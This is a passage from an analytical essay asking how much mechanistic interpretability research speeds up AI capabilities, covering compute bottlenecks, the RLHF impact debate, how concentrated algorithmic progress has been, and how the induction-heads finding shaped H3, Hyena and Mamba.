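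Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and they examined how much each company increased its research computing per employee in response. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means computing power and labour are strong substitutes.

Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the same companies now appeared to need labour and experiments in nearly fixed proportions.

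The data are not enough to choose between the two models. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10 per cent. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

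Other evidence suggests a bottleneck but doesn't establish one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's comment that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, along with an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a case in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, replaced each employee. They thought computing power for experiments would probably still limit progress, but that the copies could get considerably more out of each experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of how AI might automate its own development, leaves the question to future research.

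A shortage of computing power could raise or lower interpretability's *k*. A developer with researchers to spare might have enough computing power for only 1,000 large experiments a year. If its interpretability findings never influence which experiments it runs, losing them would not slow the developer down, and *k* is zero. But if an interpretability tool lets it stop some failing experiments early, and the computing power saved is enough for 50 more, it can run 5 per cent more experiments. If the tool took 1 per cent of the research effort, *k* is about 5.

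Better extrapolation from small experiments would have a similar effect. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a developer that can predict a frontier model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, and can therefore run a thousand times as many informative tests. Researchers who understood why a change helped a small network might be better able to predict whether it would help a large one. Mechanistic interpretability could contribute to that understanding, so the field could matter most where computing power is scarcest, even though it has very little of its own.

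### Ideas that somebody else would have found

Even a valuable finding accelerates AI only during its lead time, which is the time between its discovery and when others would have found it. Suppose an idea makes all later progress 10 per cent faster. If nobody else would have found it during the five years, it saves about 166 days. If others would have found it two years later, it saves about 66 days, and if they would have found it two months later, it saves fewer than 6.

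One critic argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and was harmful if they would not have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner or in a different way. On that view, the benefit and harm of a finding both depend on its lead time, which is how much later it would otherwise have been made.

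A low λ already allows for people duplicating one another's work, and duplicated work has a short lead time. Reducing an estimate for both a low λ and a short lead time can therefore count the same duplication twice.

The wait for a rediscovery also depends on how many others are searching and how fast they work. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automating AI research could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the returns to research hold up and no other bottleneck appears. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If AI systems took over the search soon after an idea was published, its lead time might be weeks rather than the additional year human researchers would have needed to find it.

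### The dispute over RLHF

The clearest attempt to quantify such an effect concerns RLHF, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. A second model learns to predict the ratings, so people do not have to rate every answer.

In a footnote he added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano estimated how much his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI. He called the numbers wild guesses. He thought he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top 10. He put the acceleration at a few tenths of a per cent, which perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

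Even an estimate this small implies a high relative yield. Suppose 10,000 people (an invented number) were then working to advance AI. The average person would have been responsible for 0.01 per cent of the progress, so someone who added 0.3 per cent had a *k* of about 30. With 1,000 people, *k* would be about 3. If the credit belongs to a team of ten, *k* falls to about 3 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. These figures assume that λ is 1, and a λ of 0.5 would double them.

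The estimate also covers more than safety research. Christiano thought the best argument that safety-minded people had done harm was about their help in training language models, not their work on RLHF. Training language models is capabilities research whatever the motive, so *k* for the safety work alone would be lower.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was the commenter who valued RLHF's effect at about $10 billion. His figure was for ChatGPT, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. It was first a best guess, but when Christiano questioned it, Habryka checked it against his estimate of total AI investment, $200 billion to $500 billion a year. He guessed that investment varied by about half from year to year and that products caused half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. For the $10 billion figure to hold, ChatGPT would have to account for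 8 to 20 per cent of that, which Habryka thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment. By that definition, ChatGPT had raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He then converted the money into time.

| Who estimated | What the estimate covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
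| Christiano | 2–5% more investment in a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano did not explain how he reached his estimate of one to two weeks, but it is plausible. If investment triples each year, it grows by 2 per cent in about 7 days and by 5 per cent in about 16.

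Habryka's estimate was higher mainly because he thought this money would do three to five times as much damage as other AI investment, since more of it would go directly into building general AI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Both men were guessing, and they disagreed about how investment and competition work, not about the number of safety researchers.

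They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought a chat interface that anyone could use mattered more. He compared two earlier OpenAI models and judged the one trained with RLHF only modestly better than its predecessor. But another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained the predecessor on the model answers that people had rated highest, a method some researchers would also call RLHF. The comparison may therefore understate how much human ratings contributed.

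Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a better test. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he called the result economically unviable. In a comment that supports Christiano's side of the argument, one reader suggested that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

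Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about how replaceable the work on RLHF was. Christiano had always expected somebody to develop RLHF sooner or later, and he thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would have found something equally good. Habryka replied that no other capabilities lab had set up RLHF except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He also recalled, without being certain, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF would matter much commercially, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would already have been working on it. If Habryka remembered correctly, Christiano was making the economic argument for a low *k*, which was wrong on Habryka's account of ChatGPT.

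Two later comments showed that Christiano's rule that the credits must sum to 100 per cent needs care. One was that variances add up, but the effects themselves need not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because some push it up while others push it down. The other was an example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Removing either founder removes the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice its value.

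The founders' example shows that the formula for *c* assumes interpretability's contribution can be added to everyone else's. If an advance needs both an interpretability finding and an engineer who knows how to use it, removing either one prevents the advance. A critic could then credit all of it to interpretability, and somebody else could credit all of it to engineering. Estimates of how much sooner AI arrived because of each contributor therefore need not sum to 100 per cent of the acceleration, as they would if the credit were divided into shares.

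The RLHF case makes a *k* above 1 believable for a small safety-motivated group, even using the guess of a man who was defending the work. Safety motives did not keep the yield low, probably because customers also wanted what RLHF offered, a model that did what they asked. But we can't infer interpretability's *k* from this case. RLHF is a training method, so adopting it changes the model directly, whereas an interpretability finding is an explanation that somebody must still turn into a change. Much of RLHF's supposed effect also came through a popular product and the investment that followed it. And people argue about RLHF because it became so important, but a fair average for *k* would have to include the safety projects from the same years that went nowhere.

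## Whether one insight can outweigh a difference in size

Interpretability might bring powerful AI forward by a day or by three months, depending on its relative yield, *k*. The field-size argument assumes that *k* is at most one. Critics object that research progress isn't proportional to the number of people working on it, because one good idea can be worth more than years of ordinary work.

### The case for a single insight

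Any number of people can use an idea at once. An engineer who fixes one company's training run improves one model, but a researcher who publishes a better way to train networks can improve every model trained afterwards. The effect depends on how many people use the idea, not on how many were looking for it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if rivals can easily replicate a breakthrough, they could soon catch up with its discoverer.

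Some ideas are also far more valuable than others. Hobbhahn and Chan give the transformer as their example of a finding with disproportionately large effects in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight authors, and almost every leading language model since has used some version of their design.

Large gains may also remain undiscovered, because developers have improved their models without understanding them well. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this progress to a tight feedback loop in which developers measure a system with some metric and then train the next system to do better on it, so performance can rise without a mature theory. Lucius Bushnaq expects a better understanding of models to reveal large improvements, and he sees little sign that present designs are near the limit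 of what today's hardware and data allow.

Bushnaq argues that such understanding would help capabilities as well as safety, and compares the subject to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who posts as So8res, expects that if interpretability research succeeds, researchers will find serious capability improvements by accident before they make AI safe.

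On this view, a field with 1 per cent of the researchers could produce one idea that matters more than most of what the other 99 per cent do. That possibility is worth taking seriously, since eight people at Google did something similar with the transformer. But how much it should worry us depends on how much AI progress comes from such ideas and how likely interpretability is to supply the next one.

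### How concentrated progress has been

An earlier study had estimated that developers in 2023 needed about 22,000 times less computation than in 2012 to train a language model to the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas had produced that gain.

One study began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. The researchers swapped individual components of a small modern transformer for older versions and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same score. Most of the newer components had saved less than half of the computation. The savings also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer, made the small network 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, rather than the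 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

A factor of 7.9 is much smaller than 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some ideas become more valuable as models grow. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the two trends to the computing budgets of 2023, the gap was far larger.

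A second idea also mattered more at large scale. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling rules, known as the Kaplan rules, favoured larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much computation a developer would have saved by switching from the Kaplan rules to the Chinchilla rules.

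| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Revised scaling rules | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The three gains multiply to roughly 3,400, close to the published total of 3,360. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is its fraction of the total's logarithm, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. On this measure, two ideas account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

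The total is much less certain than the ranking. The transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a leading model has. Epoch AI, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, objected that it extrapolated "heroically" across five orders of magnitude. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two trends by a quarter moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The two ideas still account for most of the gain across that range.

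The reconstruction also leaves out most improvements in data, everything after pretraining, and a gain of about 6.5-fold, which is the gap between 3,360 and the older estimate of 22,000. If that whole missing gain came from small improvements, the two large ideas would still account for about 72 per cent of the total, down from 88.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier that AI research is no "lumpier" than other research, meaning that its breakthroughs are not unusually large. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* uses citations to measure lumpiness. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have the same distribution. A field with unusually large breakthroughs should have an unusually unequal distribution, and Hanson expected recent machine learning to have the same distribution as other fields. He proposed this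 as a test that could change his mind, but he did not carry it out.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson added that the most-cited papers receive only a relatively small fraction of all citations, and that most innovation consists of many small things. He gave the example of locomotives, where the biggest jumps in the best model available make up a small part of the total improvement over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites similar evidence from computing, a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. The review found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

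Citations are a poor measure of how much an idea contributes. Hanson noted that they might reflect a paper's rank within its field instead of the size of its advance, which would give every field the same distribution however large its breakthroughs were, though he thought this unlikely. But a paper that everyone uses can collect about as many citations as one that everyone mentions in passing, even when only the first cuts the cost of training by a factor of hundreds. A commenter on his post raised another problem with counting small steps. None of the many improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb produced an explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

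I give more weight to Gundlach and colleagues on pretraining efficiency, because they measured what the counterclaim is about. Hanson's evidence is a reason not to assume other parts of AI development are equally concentrated.

### Data, computing power and the Bitter Lesson

Progress looks less concentrated in the years after developers had adopted the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text reduced the computation needed to reach a given test score twelvefold, while newer recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold.

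Beren Millidge makes a similar argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. This argument would help explain a puzzle Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs do not seem different enough to account for that gain. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent ideas both contributed, but is not sure they explain all of it.

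If better data accounts for most of the progress between design changes, interpretability has no obvious advantage in finding it. A developer can filter a text collection in fifty ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best filter, without examining how the models work internally. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones that automated researchers could find just by testing.

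Patel and Han think work on models still mattered, mainly because it made very large training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. Their experiments were too small to show that benefit. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good.

At the frontier, computing power appears to matter more than either data or design. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimates how much of each model's score on a broad test came from computing power, from progress shared by all developers, and from its developer's own methods. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the computing power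 used for the top model rose almost 5,000-fold. Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

This result is compatible with ideas playing a large role. The period began five years after the transformer appeared, so the estimates can't show what the transformer contributed. They measure how much performance developers gained from additional computing power, but that gain was as large as it was partly because the transformer could use the power well. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as developers have enough computing power to exploit them. In that case, the credit can't be divided between algorithms and computing power.

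This dependence on computing power also limits how much an early discovery can achieve. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023. If someone had invented the transformer in 2012, when less computing power was available, its advantage would have been smaller still. An equally important principle discovered by an interpretability researcher may likewise have little effect until developers have enough computing power to use it.

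In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton gives a more general reason to doubt that understanding will lead to large gains. He argues that over 70 years the most effective AI methods have been general ones that can use ever more computation. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

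Sutton's essay relies on examples he chose, and it counts against only some kinds of understanding. He objects to building the contents of minds, such as how people think about space or objects, into AI systems, because those contents are endlessly complex and a machine can learn them. He wants researchers to build in only methods for learning. The transformer fits his advice, since its design assumes little about language and makes good use of more computing power.

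Much interpretability research catalogues what a network has learned, for example by finding the pattern of activity that represents a particular city. By Sutton's reasoning, a developer would gain little from building that pattern into the next model by hand. Superposition is different because it concerns how networks in general store what they learn. Explaining it could suggest a better general method, so the Bitter Lesson is a weaker objection to Hobbhahn and Chan's example than to most of the field's work.

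### Five insights and 1 per cent of the effort

Suppose the critics are right that progress is concentrated, and five insights account for 90 per cent of a decade's algorithmic progress, 18 per cent each. Thousands of small improvements account for the other 10 per cent. Suppose also that interpretability has 1 per cent of the research effort, and that its researchers are as likely as anyone else to find either kind of idea, so *k* is one.

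Each of the five insights then has a 1 per cent chance of coming from interpretability. The chance that all five come from elsewhere is 0.99 to the fifth power, or about 95 per cent. Interpretability therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of supplying at least one insight worth 18 per cent of the decade's progress.

Even with a 5 per cent chance of something so large, interpretability's expected share, averaged over all the ways the decade could go, is still small. The five insights contribute 5 × 1% × 18%, or 0.9 per cent, and interpretability's part of the small improvements contributes another 0.1 per cent. The total is 1 per cent, the same as interpretability's share of the effort.

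The next table compares this decade with one in which 1,000 equally valuable ideas produce all the progress.

| | Five large insights and many small ones | 1,000 equal ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share | 1% | 1% |
| Most likely share | 0.1% | About 1% |
| Chance of a share above 10% | About 5% | Practically zero |
| Standard deviation | 4 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |

A heavy-tailed distribution makes the outcome much less predictable without changing its average. If two ideas are worth 72 and 16 per cent, the shares that Gundlach and colleagues found, interpretability has about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and its expected share is still 1 per cent.

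The fact that everyone can use an idea doesn't help the counterclaim, because it is also true of capabilities researchers' ideas and so increases the value of both fields' discoveries. It would raise *k* only if interpretability's ideas spread further than capabilities ideas, as they might if companies keep more of their other research secret. Mertens and colleagues found evidence that some advantages do stay inside companies. Among smaller models, some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

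A group with 1 per cent of the researchers can cause more than 1 per cent of the progress, so the counterclaim refutes a careless version of the field-size argument that rules this out. But to show that interpretability's expected share is larger than its size suggests, critics need a reason to think that an interpretability researcher is more likely than a capabilities researcher to find a large idea.

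For each large insight to have a 10 per cent chance of coming from interpretability, someone in that field would have to be 11 times as likely to find it as someone in capabilities research, which is quite a strong advantage. The field would then have a 41 per cent chance of supplying at least one of the five large insights, and an expected share of about 9 per cent.

### Who finds the large ideas

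The most promising reason to think one insight could outweigh the difference in size is that interpretability researchers don't rely on trial and error, which works best when small experiments show which ideas are good. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that is transformative at large scale may look modest in a small test, and that some ideas might even reduce performance there. A developer who screens ideas on small models could discard such an idea, whereas someone who understood why it worked might keep it.

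So far, researchers have found large ideas without reverse-engineering trained networks. The transformer came from people working on language processing, and the Chinchilla rules came from training many models and measuring their performance. The Chinchilla rules do show that careful science can help. Later studies traced the errors in the earlier Kaplan rules to experiments on models that were too small, a failure to count some of the models' parameters, and a poor choice in the training schedule. But the researchers who corrected these errors measured the results of training rather than studying the networks' internals. Two examples can't establish that *k* is low for interpretability, especially since the field hardly existed at the time, but they don't support a high *k* either.

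Another possible reason is that interpretability researchers pay attention to fundamentals. Hobbhahn and Chan think more fundamental insights are riskier because they can lead to major changes in a network's design or training. They expect less risk from probing, which tests whether a network represents a particular piece of information, and very little from a paper that finds another mechanism of a familiar kind. The commenter James Payor suggested that a researcher might clear up a detail of how training signals pass through a deep network, or make it easier to store a network's numbers at lower precision. Such help could matter a good deal if, as Patel and Han think, research on models is valuable mainly for removing obstacles to scale.

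Only part of interpretability is foundational in this sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenth of the field's effort goes into foundational questions and has a *k* of 3, while the rest has a *k* of 0.1. The average *k* is then 0.39. So even if a critic is right that foundational work is unusually productive, the field as a whole could still contribute less than its share of effort.

Even work on superposition varies in how likely it is to advance capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan add in a footnote that a sparse coding scheme would be less likely to do so than an insight into transformers that let researchers decode the overlapping concepts everywhere in a network. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field has since spent much of its effort, are a sparse coding scheme.

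Defenders of the field-size argument reply that researchers not looking for better performance rarely find it. Neel Nanda studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to solve new problems long after memorising its training examples, and said he would be quite surprised if this work proved directly useful for capabilities. He wants interpretability to value scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if the field gave high status to making models better.

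Researchers' aims don't reliably predict the effects of their work. One critic in the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that scientists studying nuclear fission had not been working on weapons. The same critic cited Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whose essays several deep-learning researchers had called influential, although he did not seem to be trying to advance capabilities. The opposing commenter doubted that Gwern explained even 0.1 per cent of the variation in capabilities, and added that "substantial" loses its meaning if a thousand contributions qualify. That answer is fair about Gwern but not about fission, where a discovery made for its own sake was the essential step toward weapons.

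A company's aims may also influence its interpretability team. One commenter guessed that Anthropic's team was under considerable pressure to produce results that helped the rest of the company, simply because people like to do work that excites their colleagues. Another thought the team probably chose its research directions with almost complete freedom. Neither offered evidence from inside the company. If the pressure exists, it would raise *k*, because some of these researchers would in effect be looking for ways to improve performance.

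Another reply is that different people often discover the same large idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus and Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. If others would soon have found an 18 per cent insight anyway, interpretability would be responsible only for it arriving sooner.

If interpretability researchers use a different method, they may find an insight years before capabilities researchers, who might never have asked the same question. Critics who stress the unusual method can therefore argue that it brings insights forward by a long time. But if trial and error would soon have produced the same idea, the method was not needed to find it. The critics' argument is strongest for discoveries that only studying a network's internals could reveal, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

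Even then, interpretability would deserve only part of the credit. Hanson observes that big ideas usually need many complementary small ones before they work, and the larger field would supply most of those. If half the value of an insight worth 18 per cent depended on later engineering, its discoverers could reasonably be credited with 9 per cent.

None of these arguments supports anything close to an elevenfold advantage. I think a *k* above one is plausible for the small part of interpretability that studies how networks learn and store information, but unlikely for the field as a whole. I base this on incentives and methods, because too few large insights are known to test it.

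### What a clean record is worth

When a few discoveries account for most of the total, the usual outcome is a poor guide to the average. In the five-insight example, interpretability supplies none of the large ideas in 95 decades out of 100. In each of those decades it contributes about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of its expected share. Hobbhahn and Chan's warning about harmless publications rests on the same point.

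If you think interpretability researchers are equally likely to be 11 times as good as others at finding large ideas or no better than average, a decade in which they find none of the five large ideas should change your mind only a little. That outcome had a 59 per cent chance if they are 11 times as good, and a 95 per cent chance if they are average. The probability you give to the higher figure should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 38 per cent, which is a fairly small change for ten years of evidence.

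The same evidence barely helps to distinguish a *k* of 1 from a *k* of 0.1. A decade with no large contribution is about 95 per cent likely if *k* is 1 and over 99 per cent likely if *k* is 0.1, so a person who began with even odds would move by only about one percentage point. Yet the expected share is ten times smaller at a *k* of 0.1. To show that *k* is low, defenders of the field-size argument need evidence about how interpretability findings influence developers' choices, because the absence of a famous breakthrough is not enough.

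The actual record is even weaker evidence, because interpretability had far less than 1 per cent of the effort for most of the period. All safety papers together made up just under 1 per cent of those accepted by the main conferences from 2019 to 2023. With 0.2 per cent of the effort and a *k* of one, the field would have had about a 1 per cent chance of producing any of five large insights. The record may also include some contributions to capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, lists several improvements to models that he traces to interpretability, which "What interpretability findings have contributed to model capabilities" examines.

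A success would be much more informative than another decade without one. If interpretability supplied one of the five insights, the probability that its researchers are 11 times as good would rise from 50 to 89 per cent. This calculation is valid only for someone who chose to watch interpretability in advance. If ten small fields each have 1 per cent of the effort and a *k* of one, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them supplies a large insight during the decade. People will remember that field and may conclude that small fields produce the big ideas, even though all ten were average.

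## What interpretability findings have contributed to model capabilities

The best-documented case of an interpretability finding influencing the design of new models began at Anthropic. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and Buffalo drew on that work to design an alternative to the transformer, and several other designs followed.

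### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. A transformer does this partly with attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If a story introduces Septimus Harrowgate, a model with induction heads can complete the surname the next time it reads "Septimus", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

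Two heads in different layers work together to do this. The earlier head adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Harrowgate" is marked as following "Septimus". When "Septimus" appears again, the later head attends to the token with that mark, "Harrowgate", and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, because it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

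Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They followed 34 transformers through training. In-context learning improved abruptly early on, just as the induction heads formed. When they changed the models' design in a way that altered when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, which they called preliminary.

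A later experiment supports the causal claim at a somewhat larger scale. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three language models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

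Olsson and colleagues said they studied these mechanisms for safety reasons, and did not propose a better model. But their work suggested which ability a language model most needs, and other researchers could test for that ability in a tiny network, using little compute.

### From a recall test to H3

Attention is expensive for long texts. Every token can draw on every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

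*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at step *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the four matrices. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models still predicted language worse than transformers did.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to look for the reason. In the induction head test, a special marker appears in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a letter, and has to output the number paired with that letter (2 for "a"). Fu and colleagues cited the Anthropic paper for the claim that this kind of ability accounts for most in-context learning in transformers.

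A two-layer attention network scored 100 per cent on both the induction head test and the associative recall test. On the induction head test, two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 per cent, where guessing would give 5 per cent. On associative recall, they scored 86 and 78 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and the ability to compare tokens in different parts of a sequence.

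Their new layer, H3, supplies both by combining two state space models. One holds the most recent tokens, so when the network reads the 2 in the example, it still holds the "a" that came just before. Multiplying the two signals passes the 2 to the other state space model, which keeps it for the rest of the sequence. At the end, another multiplication outputs the 2 only if the current token is "a". H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent.

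H3 also improved predictions of real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text and compared H3 with Gated State Spaces (GSS), an earlier design for language. They also tried hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers.

| Design | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
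|---|---|---|
| GSS | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary transformer scored 20.6. The H3 hybrid beat it by 1 point and the GSS hybrid beat it by 0.8 points, even though GSS on its own had failed both recall tests. H3 was 3 points better than GSS without attention, but only 0.2 points better when both had two attention layers. Attention already supplied most of the ability that H3 was designed to add, so the hybrid's success is only weak evidence of the interpretability finding's value.

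The paper's other contribution was FlashConv, software that runs state space models efficiently on graphics chips. Fu and colleagues considered it critical for training models with billions of parameters. Their largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard text collection, against 5.7 for a public transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed came from the fixed-size state, which state space models had before anyone applied the recall tests to them.

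### Hyena and the retests

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended H3 and credited interpretability more openly, describing its tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". It made the recall tests harder by using longer sequences and more kinds of token, and found that the designs that did best on these tests also did best on real text. Hyena could recall an item from a sequence of 131,000 tokens with 97 per cent accuracy.

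Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with about a fifth less training computation at 355 million parameters, but with under 1 per cent less at roughly 150 million. Poli and colleagues tested no language model above a billion parameters and described the results as promising for models below that size.

The gains looked smaller when a group that included some of the same researchers repeated the comparison. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data, using a more modern transformer as the baseline. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.4, Hyena 10.1 and H3 10.4. On average, tokens that needed recall accounted for 82 per cent of the gap between attention and the alternatives, although they made up only 6.4 per cent of the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted those tokens better than a Hyena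 model 20 times its size.

The recall tests that Hyena and H3 had passed were too easy. Each sequence required recalling only one item, always at the same position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text often requires several recalls at different distances, with tens of thousands of possible tokens. Arora and colleagues proposed a test called multi-query associative recall, which has many questions per sequence. The induction-head work had pointed to the right ability, but researchers needed ordinary training runs and measurements to show that the new designs still lacked much of it.

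Mamba, the best-known successor, dealt with part of this problem. In earlier state space models, the matrices are the same for every token, so the network can't adjust what it stores based on the token. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made several of these matrices depend on the current token. They explained the change with two examples, including the induction head task, and built Mamba's basic block partly from H3's. In their own tests, a 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

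Gu and Dao also wrote that earlier researchers had tried special cases of the same idea, and that the main obstacle was speed. The usual fast method of computing a state space model stops working once the matrices vary from token to token, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm for graphics chips. The induction head task helped to show what was missing, but without the algorithm Mamba would have been too slow to use.

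Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, then combined two kinds of attention in a design called Based. One is linear attention, a cheap approximation that keeps a fixed-size state. The other is exact attention over only the last few dozen tokens. They compared models with about 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy in extracting facts from documents | Tokens generated per millisecond |
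|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73% | 1 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24% | 24 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 13% | 26 |

The models have similar perplexity but differ widely on a task that depends on recall, where Based did better than Mamba but much worse than the transformer. At a smaller size, H3 had the worst perplexity of the four, 10.6 compared with 8.6 for Mamba.

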